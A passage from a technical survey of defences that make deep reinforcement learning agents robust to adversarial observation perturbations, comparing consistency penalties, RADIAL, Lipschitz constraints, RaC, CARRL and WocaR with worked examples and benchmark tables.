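The second algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), picks one exact action for each observation, without any randomness. Two exact actions have a total variation distance of 1 however close together they are. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining bell-curve noise of spread σ around each action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the gap between the actions. The SA-DDPG penalty is

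λ √(2/π) (1/σ) Σₛ max over z in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(z)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance. The factor √(2/π) is twice what the definition above implies, because their calculation omits the ½, but a different choice of λ makes up for that.

For a DQN, the aim is to keep the top-ranked action a* on top. The SA-DQN penalty is

λ Σₛ max{ max over z in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(z, a) − Q(z, a*)], −c },

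where c is a small positive constant. Suppose c is 1 and, at the worst permitted observation, braking leads its closest rival by only 0.2. The term for this state is −0.2, and training tries to widen the lead. Once the lead reaches 1 everywhere in the neighbourhood, the term stays at −1 and has no further influence on training.

An agent can fully satisfy all three penalties by doing the same thing whatever it sees, so their timing matters. In the Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained for 1.5 million steps without a penalty, gradually raised ε to its target over the next 4 million, and kept it there for the last 500,000. This presumably lets the agent learn the game before the penalty can make it less responsive to the screen.

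### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over observations, which the training program has to estimate at every update. One way is to search by gradient, as an attacker would. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues take ten noisy gradient steps, as in the MAD attack. If the search misses the worst observation, the penalty is too small.

The alternative is to calculate limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any permitted observation. Suppose a tiny network computes the lead of braking over accelerating from a single number x, the error in the observed gap, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons,

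h₁ = max(0, 2 + x) and h₂ = max(0, x),

and the lead is h₁ − 2h₂. Trying all values of x shows that the lead is never below 1.

Interval bound propagation passes a range through the network one layer at a time. In this example, h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the lead lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. This range contains every value the lead can take, but it is too wide, because its lower end combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = −1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 1. Because the range includes negative numbers, the calculation can't rule out a change of action.

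A convex relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on x. The bend in h₂ is awkward to optimise over, so the method encloses it between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₂ is at most (x + 1)/2, so the lead is at least 2 + x − (x + 1) = 1, which proves that the car will brake. The relaxed bound is exact here, but in a deep network the bound gets looser with each layer. When training minimises such an upper bound on the penalty, the true penalty can't exceed the bound.

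Computing interval bounds takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Zhang and colleagues found the bounds too loose for stable training and combined them with a tighter relaxation. An ordinary Atari agent took roughly 15 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 40 hours with gradient search and 50 with the relaxation.

The table gives the nominal score, then the robust score under the same attacks and budgets as the earlier undefended scores. The agents controlling the robots are trained with PPO.

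| Task | No defence | Penalty by gradient search | Penalty by output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

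Output bounds did better on Atari, while gradient search did better on the robots. Perhaps a ten-step search misses the most harmful changes among thousands of pixels but finds nearly the worst observation among Hopper's 11 numbers. Loose bounds would then only make Hopper's penalty heavier than it should be. Humanoid, with 376 observed numbers, fits that explanation less well.

The defence did little harm to nominal scores at these budgets. The Freeway score fell from 34 to 30 with output bounds, while the Humanoid score rose by more than 1,000 points, a gain that held up when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times. Among the DDPG agents, the Walker2d score rose from 1,870 to 4,540 without an attack and from 790 to 1,986 under the strongest attack.

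The defence is weakest on Hopper. MAD reduced the score of the agent trained with the gradient-search penalty only from 3,523 to 2,997, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,403. The penalty measures changes of action the same way MAD does, so it's not surprising that it protects best against MAD.

### RADIAL, which weights changes of action by their cost

The SA-DQN penalty treats every change of action alike. In the earlier example, where braking is worth 20, changing lane 19 and accelerating 0, it works as hard to prevent an unnecessary lane change as to prevent a crash. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced a defence called RADIAL that takes the difference into account. Its training loss is

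L = κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv,

where L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv is an adversarial loss computed from interval bounds, and κ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary training corresponds to κ = 1, and lowering κ puts more emphasis on robustness.

For a DQN, L_adv measures how far the intervals of the other actions overlap with that of the action taken, a. For each other action y, let g = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) be the value lost by switching to it. The loss is the average over training steps of

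Σ_y g · max(0, upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + g/2).

The g/2 term sets a safety margin, which is larger for worse actions. Suppose the attacker can shift each value estimate by up to 6. Braking then ranges from 14 to 26, changing lane from 13 to 25, and accelerating from −6 to 6. Changing lane overlaps braking by 25 − 14 = 11, and the margin of 0.5 brings this to 11.5. Its weight is 1, so it adds 11.5 to the loss. The interval for accelerating ends 8 below the one for braking, which is 2 short of the required margin of 10. With a weight of 20, it adds 40. Training treats g as a constant, so the network can't reduce the loss simply by making its value estimates more alike.

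Oikarinen and colleagues also tried minimising an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack, but the overlap loss worked better for DQN agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which builds on RADIAL, uses the overlap loss for the same reason.

Continuous actions have no separate intervals to compare, so RADIAL-PPO uses the upper-limit approach. It replaces each action's new probability in PPO's objective with the worst one the bounds allow, which is the lowest if the action's advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative. For example, if braking has a positive advantage and its probability could fall to 0.7, while accelerating has a negative advantage and its probability could rise to 0.3, the agent trains with those two values. It can improve its loss by raising the lowest possible probability of good actions or reducing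 the highest possible probability of bad ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL needs between a half and a tenth of the training computation of Zhang and colleagues' method. In Belaire and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, the RADIAL agent scored 3,737 without an attack, and 2,401 and 3,070 under two myopic attacks, MAD and PGD respectively. Compared with their undefended agent, it scored about a tenth lower without an attack, but more than twice as high under MAD and 24 times as high under PGD.

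Neither RADIAL nor the SA penalties train the agent on changes outside the budget. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested agents on images with altered brightness, contrast or rotation, or with compression artefacts. Ordinary agents withstood these changes better than agents trained with RADIAL or the SA penalty. This matters for agents that use cameras, because changes in lighting are more common than computed noise.

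### Lipschitz policies

A penalty covers only the states that occur in training and the budget the designer chose. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the policy can change everywhere. A policy has Lipschitz constant L if

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of observations x and y.

An attacker with budget ε can then move the action by at most Lε, even on an observation unlike any in training. A designer can enforce the limit layer by layer, because a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For example, a network with three layers whose constants are 2, 2 and 0.5 has a constant of at most 2. A softer version, Lipschitz regularisation, penalises steep changes without forbidding them. Zhang and colleagues credit Russo and Proutiere with proposing it in 2019, but only for DQN agents.

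Regularisation can reduce reward when a task requires sharp changes in action. A driving agent, for example, may need to go from accelerating to braking hard as the gap to the car ahead shrinks by a metre or two. An agent trained with a penalty can still learn to do this if the extra reward is worth it, but a strict constraint rules out sharp changes anywhere.

A policy would have to be severely constrained for the total variation bound to give a real guarantee. Suppose a joint's torque has a spread of 0.5 and the attacker has Hopper's budget of 0.075. Keeping δ below 0.01 means the attacker must not be able to move the torque by more than about 0.01, so L must be below about 0.13. A shift of one standard deviation in an observed angle could then change the torque by at most 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is probably too weak a response for the robot to hop.

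### From a penalty to a constraint

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO look like different ideas, but Andam and colleagues show that both limit the same quantity, the gap G between the agent's return without an attack and its return against the optimal attacker. Let D be the total variation distance between the normal and the attacked policy, averaged over the states of normal play. The bound behind SA-PPO is

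G ≤ 2MD/(1 − γ)².

For RADIAL they derive

G ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2γA_max D/(1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and E[A(s, a)] is the average advantage of the actions that the attacked agent takes in the states of normal play. The term with the average advantage is what RADIAL minimises, apart from PPO's clipping. It measures how bad the attacker's chosen actions are. The term with D covers the agent's drift into states it would not normally visit, and it has the same form as the SA penalty. This gives a reason to use the two defences together.

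Andam and colleagues also derive a bound for WocaR-PPO, which belongs with the maximin defences because it trains on estimated worst-case values. WocaR's term in this bound equals −G, by an identity that they use in their proofs. The bound therefore becomes G ≤ −G + 4MD/(1 − γ)², which is only the SA bound rearranged.

Their practical proposal concerns the weight λ, which designers usually choose by training many agents with different values. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the ordinary return subject to G ≤ ηJ, where J is the absolute value of the agent's current return and η the fraction the designer is willing to lose. Since G is hard to measure during training, an upper bound C takes its place. After each round of training, the weight changes by

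λ ← max(0, λ + step × (C − ηJ)).

λ rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls once the bound is within it. A fixed penalty is the special case in which λ stays constant. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the SA and RADIAL bounds for C. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires that the worst-case return not fall from one round to the next.

In principle, the designer now sets a tolerable loss, such as 20%, instead of a weight with no obvious meaning. But the bounds are loose, which can make the constraint very strict. With γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, a 20% tolerance under the SA bound requires an average distance D of at most 0.001. If training never brings D that low, λ rises to the cap that Andam and colleagues set and then acts as a fixed weight. They do not show how λ changed. They also estimate M from recent experience and leave out terms for the change in policy between rounds, so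 the constraint is only approximate. Their RaC-Radial agent, trained on Hopper with a 20% tolerance, lost 43% of its score under the worst attack.

Results were also sensitive to η, and a stricter tolerance did not always help. Under Robust Sarsa, RaC-SA on Walker2d scored 4,858 with a tolerance of 10% and 1,679 with 50%. But RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah scored 888 with 10% and 4,680 with 20%.

Andam and colleagues tested each agent unusually thoroughly, using 2,328 attackers with different settings: 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of SA-RL and 432 of Robust Sarsa. Training and running them took about 33,000 processor-hours. The table gives the nominal score followed by the lowest score across the three types of attack.

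| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
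| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty raised the worst-case scores of both RADIAL and WocaR on every task, often by thousands of points. The evidence for a learned weight is weaker. A RaC method had the highest worst-case score on each task, but the winner was RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two. RaC-SA did slightly worse than plain SA on Hopper, and RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah. Andam and colleagues selected the trained agents to report by their performance under attack, so these scores are for the best agent of each kind, not a typical one.

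On Hopper, even the best method scored only 1,487 points under attack, about 500 more than an agent would earn by standing still. Plain RADIAL scored 859, far below the 2,401 that Belaire and colleagues measured under MAD. The agents and test conditions differed, but much of the gap is probably due to attackers that take account of reward and, for PA-AD and SA-RL, plan over the whole episode.

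## What a successful attack costs a regularised policy

Regularisation makes attacks succeed less often, but *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) argues that the successful ones still do great damage. The performance difference lemma, a standard result, makes this argument precise.

### Frequency times cost

Suppose the agent's policy is deterministic, so that π(s) is a single action. V and A still refer to play without an attack, V_ν is the agent's value under attack, and the subscript t marks the step of the episode. The lemma states that

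V(s₀) − V_ν(s₀) = E Σₜ γᵗ [−A(sₜ, π(zₜ))],

where E is the average over episodes under attack. To prove it, note that rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is on average the advantage of the action taken at step t. When these terms are added with weights γᵗ, every value after V(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the return under attack minus V(s₀).

The action that a deterministic policy would choose anyway has an advantage of zero, so steps where the attack fails drop out of the sum. For undiscounted scores, the lemma then becomes

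loss = successful attacks per episode × average advantage lost per success.

This is an equality, unlike the bounds in the previous section, because it uses the states the agent visits under attack rather than those it visits in normal play.

In a hypothetical example, one car drives in a narrow gap between two lorries and another keeps its distance from all traffic. An attacker makes six attempts per episode against each. Only 5% of attempts succeed against the first car, but a wrong action there usually causes a crash, and the car loses 15 points on average. Against the second car 60% succeed, but it has room to recover and loses half a point each time. On average, the first car loses 6 × 0.05 × 15 = 4.5 points per episode and the second loses 6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.8.

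A consistency penalty directly reduces how often attacks succeed, but not how much reward the agent loses when one does. Because the penalty is part of the training loss and not the reward, it gives the agent no reason to avoid states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. For example, a car that drives through a narrow gap learns to hold its course more firmly, but does not learn to avoid the gap.

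RADIAL is a partial exception, because it weights each possible change of action by the value the agent would lose. Belaire, Varakantham and Lo (2023), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Regret Neighborhoods*, acknowledge that this improves on the SA penalty. If the weights are accurate, the changes that remain possible should lose the agent less value on average. But RADIAL doesn't reward the car for leaving the gap either.

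The criticism is also weaker for robots. When actions are continuous, almost every attack changes the action at least slightly, so the total harm depends almost entirely on how much each change does. That harm grows with the size of the change, which a consistency penalty limits. If the agent's normal action is the best available and value falls smoothly on either side of it, halving the change cuts the immediate harm to about a quarter.

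### Few successes and a low score

To support their complaint, Belaire and colleagues ran the strategically timed attack on the fast variant of highway-env, where they report a nominal score above 22 for every agent. They compared RADIAL, the maximin defence WocaR, and their own three RAD agents, which are trained to limit regret. Regret here is the gap between an agent's value without an attack and its value under one. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming that the attempts are per episode and that each agent starts from 22 points.

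| Agent | Attempts | Success rate | Score | Successes per episode | Points lost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 | 59 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 0.72 | 21 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

RADIAL has the lowest attack success rate and score, while RAD-CHT has the highest of both. But a loss of 59 points per successful attack is impossible under the default reward, where returns lie between 0 and 30. With 0.3 successful attacks per episode, at least 70% of episodes contain none, and those episodes alone should keep the average score above 15. If RADIAL's nominal score is 28.55, as Belaire and colleagues report in their main results, that minimum rises to about 20 and the discrepancy grows.

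The count of six attempts doesn't fit the default reward either. In the driving tests, the attacker could perturb only every second step, and a car with an average score of 4.16 survives for about seven steps at most, which leaves time for about four attempts.

One possible explanation is that the scores and success rates come from different episodes. The data are captioned "an example set" of attacks, and a single episode with six attempts cannot have a success rate of 5%.

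A changed reward is another possible explanation, and it might also explain the undefended DQN's score of 3.68 ± 35.41 under a learned attack. That score would fit if about a quarter of episodes ended in crashes worth −55 and the rest scored about 25. A crash score of −53 would also account for RADIAL's row, if its nominal score is 28.55 and every successful attack causes a crash. However, RADIAL scored 2.42 ± 1.3 under the same learned attack, and a mixture of good episodes and crashes would have a much wider spread. Belaire and colleagues don't mention a changed reward, so the scores remain unexplained.

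Their point about the loss per successful attack holds even if the 5% is wrong. If all six attempts on RADIAL had succeeded, each success would still have lowered the score by about 3 points, more than seven times the figure for RAD-CHT. This assumes that the scores and RAD-CHT's row are correct. The comparison between RAD-PPO and RAD-DRN supports their complaint less. RAD-PPO lost slightly more per successful attack but still scored 8 points higher, because far fewer attacks succeeded.

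### More tasks and stronger attackers

The table covers one environment and comes from a paper promoting a rival defence. That paper's main results compare RADIAL and WocaR in more environments. In the driving tasks, one attacker was trained with Q-learning to shift the observed position of a nearby vehicle in order to minimise the agent's return. The robot tasks used MAD instead. Each cell below gives the nominal score, the score under the learned attack or MAD, and the score under PGD.

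| Task | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|
| highway-fast | 28.6 / 2.4 / 15.0 | 21.5 / 6.2 / 6.2 |
| merge | 14.9 / 11.3 / 11.0 | 14.9 / 12.0 / 11.7 |
| roundabout | 10.3 / 5.3 / 8.8 | 6.8 / 6.1 / 6.5 |
| intersection | 10.0 / 2.4 / 9.6 | 10.0 / 9.5 / 3.3 |
| Hopper | 3,737 / 2,401 / 3,070 | 3,136 / 1,510 / 2,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 / 4,008 / 3,911 | 3,993 / 3,530 / 3,475 |
| Walker2d | 5,251 / 3,895 / 3,480 | 4,594 / 3,928 / 3,944 |

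At the intersection, RADIAL kept 96% of its score under PGD and 24% under the learned attack. The highway and roundabout results show the same pattern, but the merging results do not. We would expect this pattern if the complaint is right, because PGD searches for any change of action, while the learned attack searches for changes that reduce the score most. But the learned attack also searched a neighbourhood about 20% wider than the one used to train the RAD agents. If that was also wider than RADIAL's training budget, some of the damage came from observations outside the range RADIAL was trained to withstand.

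WocaR did the reverse at the intersection. It withstood the learned attack but lost two-thirds of its score to PGD. A maximin defence should protect against both attacks.

On the robots, RADIAL scored higher than WocaR in four of the six tests under attack, most clearly on Hopper under MAD (2,401 against 1,510). It also had higher nominal scores, and lost a larger share of them in five of the six tests. Both attacks are myopic, so they may have missed the most damaging changes. RADIAL still beat WocaR on all three robots against the much stronger attackers of Andam and colleagues, which doesn't support the idea that regularised robots are more fragile.

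### Changes to the image that training did not cover

Ezgi Korkmaz has argued in a series of papers that consistency training has drawbacks that the usual attacks don't reveal. The first is vulnerability to perturbations unlike those in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Korkmaz computed perturbations on an ordinary agent that plays CrazyClimber, an Atari climbing game, and added them to the observations of defended agents in other games. The perturbations reduced the defended agents' performance by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. They were probably larger than 1/255, since regularised agents keep a Pong score of 21 under PGD with that budget. Even so, the attacker needed neither the defended agent's network nor an agent trained on the same game.

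The paper that found ordinary agents better at withstanding natural image changes, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, contains two experiments that point in different directions. In the first, Korkmaz applied six changes to the screens of BankHeist and Pong: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a change of perspective, blur, rotation and a shift by a pixel or two. Three agents played under each change, one ordinary, one trained with the SA penalty and one with RADIAL. Korkmaz measured the damage as

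(score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score).

In 35 of the 36 combinations of agent, game and change, the agent lost at least 80% of its score by this measure. The exception was the regularised SA agent under blur in BankHeist, which lost 0.3%, while the ordinary agent lost 98%. Korkmaz reused settings that had already defeated the ordinary agents, and most were too harsh to show which agent was more robust.

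The main claim depends on the second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, the defended agent lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary agent lost almost none. An increase of 20 brightens the picture by about 8% of the full range.

Korkmaz's explanation is that computed perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, while a change of brightness affects broad areas of the image. An agent trained to ignore fine detail may come to depend more on the broad pattern. That is plausible, but even the smallest change in this range exceeds a training budget of 1/255. The defended agent therefore failed outside the defence's stated limits, in a way that an undefended agent did not.

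*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Korkmaz, measured how strongly the agent's loss responds to small changes in the observation at each state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied much more from state to state in defended agents than in ordinary ones. An agent with low average sensitivity can therefore still be easy to mislead in a few states. An attacker that can choose when to act would look for those states, and the average success of an attack made at every step would give little information about them.

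### Distorted action values

*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, ICLR 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how much reward an agent loses when its action is changed. "Counterfactuality" here means that an agent has sensible value estimates for actions it does not take. A DQN plays well as long as its top-ranked action is right, so its other estimates can be badly wrong without lowering its score when it is not under attack.

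Korkmaz tests regularised policies without perturbing their observations. The agent plays normally except in a randomly chosen fraction of states, where the experimenter makes it take the action it ranks second. A second version uses the action the agent ranks last. Korkmaz plots the share of the score lost as the fraction rises from 0 to 1 and reports the area under the curve. A larger area means a greater loss, and an area of 0 would mean that the substitution did no harm at any fraction.

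| Game | Second-ranked action, ordinary agent | Second-ranked action, regularised agent | Last-ranked action, ordinary agent | Last-ranked action, regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.241 |

The regularised agents lost more than the ordinary ones when they took their second choice, and more than twice as much in BankHeist. In all three games, they also lost more by taking their second choice than their last, so on this test they ranked the two in the wrong order. The ordinary agents ranked them correctly, although the two losses were close in Freeway.

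This test gives better support than the highway table does to the complaint that successful attacks on regularised agents are damaging. A perturbation that barely changes the agent's ranking of actions will usually promote its second choice, which tends to be a bad one for a regularised agent. The test still differs from a real attack because it replaces actions at random moments, including many when no permitted perturbation could have changed the agent's action.

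The areas also mix two possible causes. A regularised agent may play in a way that makes every mistake more harmful, like the car in the narrow gap, or it may misjudge which mistakes lose little reward. Freeway helps to separate these causes because its standard version has only three actions, so the agent's second and last choices are the only alternatives to its first. Averaged over both, the area is 0.296 for the regularised agent and 0.307 for the ordinary one. Mistakes in general were therefore no more harmful for the regularised agent, and the damage came from ranking the alternatives badly. BankHeist and RoadRunner have many more actions, so the same calculation can't separate the two causes there.

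The distortion also appears in other defences. Korkmaz obtained similar results with Optimal Robust Policy, the method behind the CAR-DQN agents mentioned earlier. In the supplementary material of *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, taking the second-ranked action in RoadRunner had a mild effect on the ordinary agent and a dramatic one on the RADIAL agent. This is a particular problem for RADIAL because its weights come from the agent's own value estimates. If those estimates rank a harmful action second, RADIAL treats a switch to it as nearly harmless and does little to prevent it.

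Korkmaz also offers two mathematical examples of how the distortion could arise, both with value functions that are linear in the observation. In the first, two states lie a distance of 1 apart. For an attack budget of ε = 0.05, the true values of two actions are 0.005 and 0 in one state, and 0.8 and 1 in the other. A linear function that matches all four values must change its ranking at a distance of about 0.024 from the first state, which is within the budget. A function that assigns 0.8 and 0.7 in the first state keeps the correct action on top throughout the budget, but it gives that action 160 times its true value. The change of action that this prevents would have reduced the value by only 0.005, but the penalty does not take the size of that loss into account.

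The SA penalty can cause training to rank the lower-valued actions in the wrong order. It depends only on the gap between the best action and its strongest rival, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the rival's estimate, whatever that rival's true value. For example, if three actions have true values of 1, 0.2 and 0.19, estimates of 1.05, 0.19 and 0.1995 give a lower regularised loss than the true values do, because they widen the best action's lead and their errors are small. But these estimates rank the third action above the second.

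However, Korkmaz's version of the penalty omits the constant c, which caps the lead that training rewards. In this example, with ε = 0.1, the true values already give the best action a lead of about 0.66 at the worst permitted observation. If c is smaller than that, the distortion does not lower the original penalty. The example shows that rewarding an ever wider lead can corrupt the other estimates, and the experiments show that corruption in trained agents, but it is unproven that the first causes the second.

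The regularised agents also overestimated the value of their best action, rating it higher than ordinary agents with similar scores did. Korkmaz concludes that the whole approach needs rethinking and draws a contrast with human decision-making, but the game scores are weak evidence for that contrast. The researchers who developed the criticised methods do not appear to have published a reply.

Inaccurate Q values could also mislead an attacker. Some attacks use the agent's Q values to decide when to strike or which action to induce. Against a regularised agent, they may aim for an action that has a very low Q value but does little harm. An attacker that trains its own critic, as in Robust Sarsa, avoids this mistake.

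## Maximin training, which prepares for the worst true state

Maximin training scores each action by the lowest value that any permitted perturbation could produce. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid states where one wrong action loses a lot of reward, which a consistency penalty does not. The drawback is that the agent stays cautious even when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose the driving agent's observation z shows the car ahead as far away. The attacker's budget is large enough that the car could really be far, at a medium distance or near, so N(z) contains all three states. The table gives the reward for each action in each state.

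| Action | Car is far | Car is at medium distance | Car is near | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 10 | 6 | −10 | −10 |
| Keep speed | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that trusts the observation goes fast, while a maximin agent compares the lowest reward for each action and brakes. If the car is near, braking earns 13 points more than going fast. If there is no attack and the car is far, braking earns 7 points less. Keeping speed would earn 4 points more than braking when the observation is true and only 1 point less in the worst case, but the agent still brakes because the maximin rule uses only the worst-case rewards in the last column.

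### CARRL, which picks the action with the highest lower bound

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) applies this rule to a DQN after ordinary training. At each step, its method, CARRL, calculates for every action a lower bound Q_low(z, a) on the network's estimate Q(s, a) over all s in N(z). The agent then takes the action with the highest Q_low.

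The calculation uses a convex relaxation, as some regularisation defences do. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the observation, with a constant c and a slope wᵢ for each component i. Its lowest value over the neighbourhood is

Q_low(z, a) = c + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ − Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|,

where c and the slopes depend on the action. The last sum is the effect of moving every component by its full budget in the harmful direction. Each component has its own budget εᵢ, so a robot that knows its destination exactly but measures a pedestrian's position badly can set the budget for the destination to zero. In a collision-avoidance task, each decision took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary DQN.

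CARRL also limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. If Q_high is the corresponding upper bound, the shortfall is at most

max over a of Q_high(z, a) − Q_low(z, chosen action).

With exact bounds, the driving table gives 10 − 3 = 7, the amount braking loses if the car is far away. This guarantee applies to the network's estimates, which can be badly wrong for the lower-ranked actions that CARRL often chooses.

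The defender has to assume a budget, which may differ from the attacker's. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, an attack with a budget of 0.075 cut the ordinary DQN's score from 200 to 105. CARRL, with an assumed budget of 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack. In the collision-avoidance task, where a robot steers around a pedestrian, raising the assumed budget at first reduced collisions and increased reward, but reward dropped sharply above about 0.2. With an assumed budget of 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its destination, even though its observations were accurate. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot's cautious actions, which took it to positions unlike those it had seen in training, so its value estimates there were unreliable.

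In Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. As in the other two tasks, CARRL scored highest when its assumed budget roughly matched the attacker's. Against random noise, the best assumed budget was smaller than the largest possible error, presumably because random errors seldom produce the worst case.

These tests somewhat favoured CARRL. In Pong, the defence allowed for only upward corrections to the ball's position, which built knowledge of the attack into it. In the other tasks, the attacker computed its perturbations against the ordinary DQN, and an attacker that took CARRL's rule into account might have done more damage.

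CARRL can score poorly even without an attack. In unattacked Atari games, Belaire and colleagues report that CARRL scored 13 in Pong and 849 in BankHeist, while an undefended PPO agent scored 21 and 1,350. An undefended DQN is a closer comparison, because CARRL is an addition to a DQN, and those of Zhang and colleagues scored 21 in Pong and 1,308 in BankHeist. CARRL's BankHeist score is more than a third lower than that of either undefended agent.

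### WocaR, which estimates the worst case over a whole episode

CARRL's value estimates come from play without an attacker, so it allows for an attack on the current observation but treats every later observation as true. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object that a seemingly safe action can lead to a state where the next attack is disastrous.

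Their method, WocaR, trains an extra network to estimate Q_worst(s, a), the return if the agent takes action a in state s and an optimal attacker perturbs every later observation. During training the program knows the true states. It therefore considers which actions an attacker could cause in each state, not which states could lie behind an observation. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that the agent would take on some permitted observation of s. For each stored step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training does the following:

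1. It calculates bounds on the policy's output around s′ and lists every action that the bounds cannot rule out.
2. It finds the action a′ on this list with the lowest Q_worst(s′, a′). For continuous actions, this takes 50 steps of gradient search.
3. It moves the estimate Q_worst(s, a) towards r + γQ_worst(s′, a′).

Averaged over the possible next states, the target in the third step is what Liang and colleagues call the worst-attack Bellman operator:

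(TQ)(s, a) = E[r + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

If the policy is fixed and A_adv is exact, applying this operator repeatedly provably gives the agent's true value against the optimal attacker. WocaR estimates this value without training an attacker or collecting extra experience.

In the earlier example of the car behind the lorry, braking is worth 20, changing lane 19 and accelerating 0. Suppose these values already allow for later attacks. If an attacker can only make the car brake or change lane, the position has a worst-case value of 19. If the attacker can also make it accelerate, the worst-case value is 0, and the agent learns to avoid the position.

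WocaR then trains the agent on three goals at once:

L = L_RL + κ_wst L_wst + κ_reg L_reg.

L_RL is the ordinary loss. L_wst is lower when the agent prefers actions with a high Q_worst. L_reg is the SA penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the choice of action matters more. For a DQN, this weight is ω(s), which some attackers also use to choose when to attack. Including L_reg makes WocaR a hybrid of maximin training and regularisation.

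The mixing weight κ_wst controls how much the worst case counts. Adding κ times each action's lowest reward to its reward in the observed state applies a similar mixture to the driving table. Going fast then scores 10 − 10κ, keeping speed scores 7 + 2κ, and braking scores 3 + 3κ. The agent goes fast if κ is below 0.25, keeps its speed if κ is between 0.25 and 4, and brakes if κ is above 4.

Liang and colleagues compared DQN agents under a budget of 3/255. Each cell in the table gives the nominal score followed by the score under the learned attacker PA-AD.

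| Agent | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 21.0 / −19.0 | 1,308 / 102 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 18.7 | 1,245 / 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 13.2 | 1,178 / 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 19.7 | 1,220 / 754 |

Without attacks, WocaR lost no reward in Pong and 7% in BankHeist, far less than CARRL lost. In BankHeist it also kept about 50% more reward under attack than the two regularised agents. Training took 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN.

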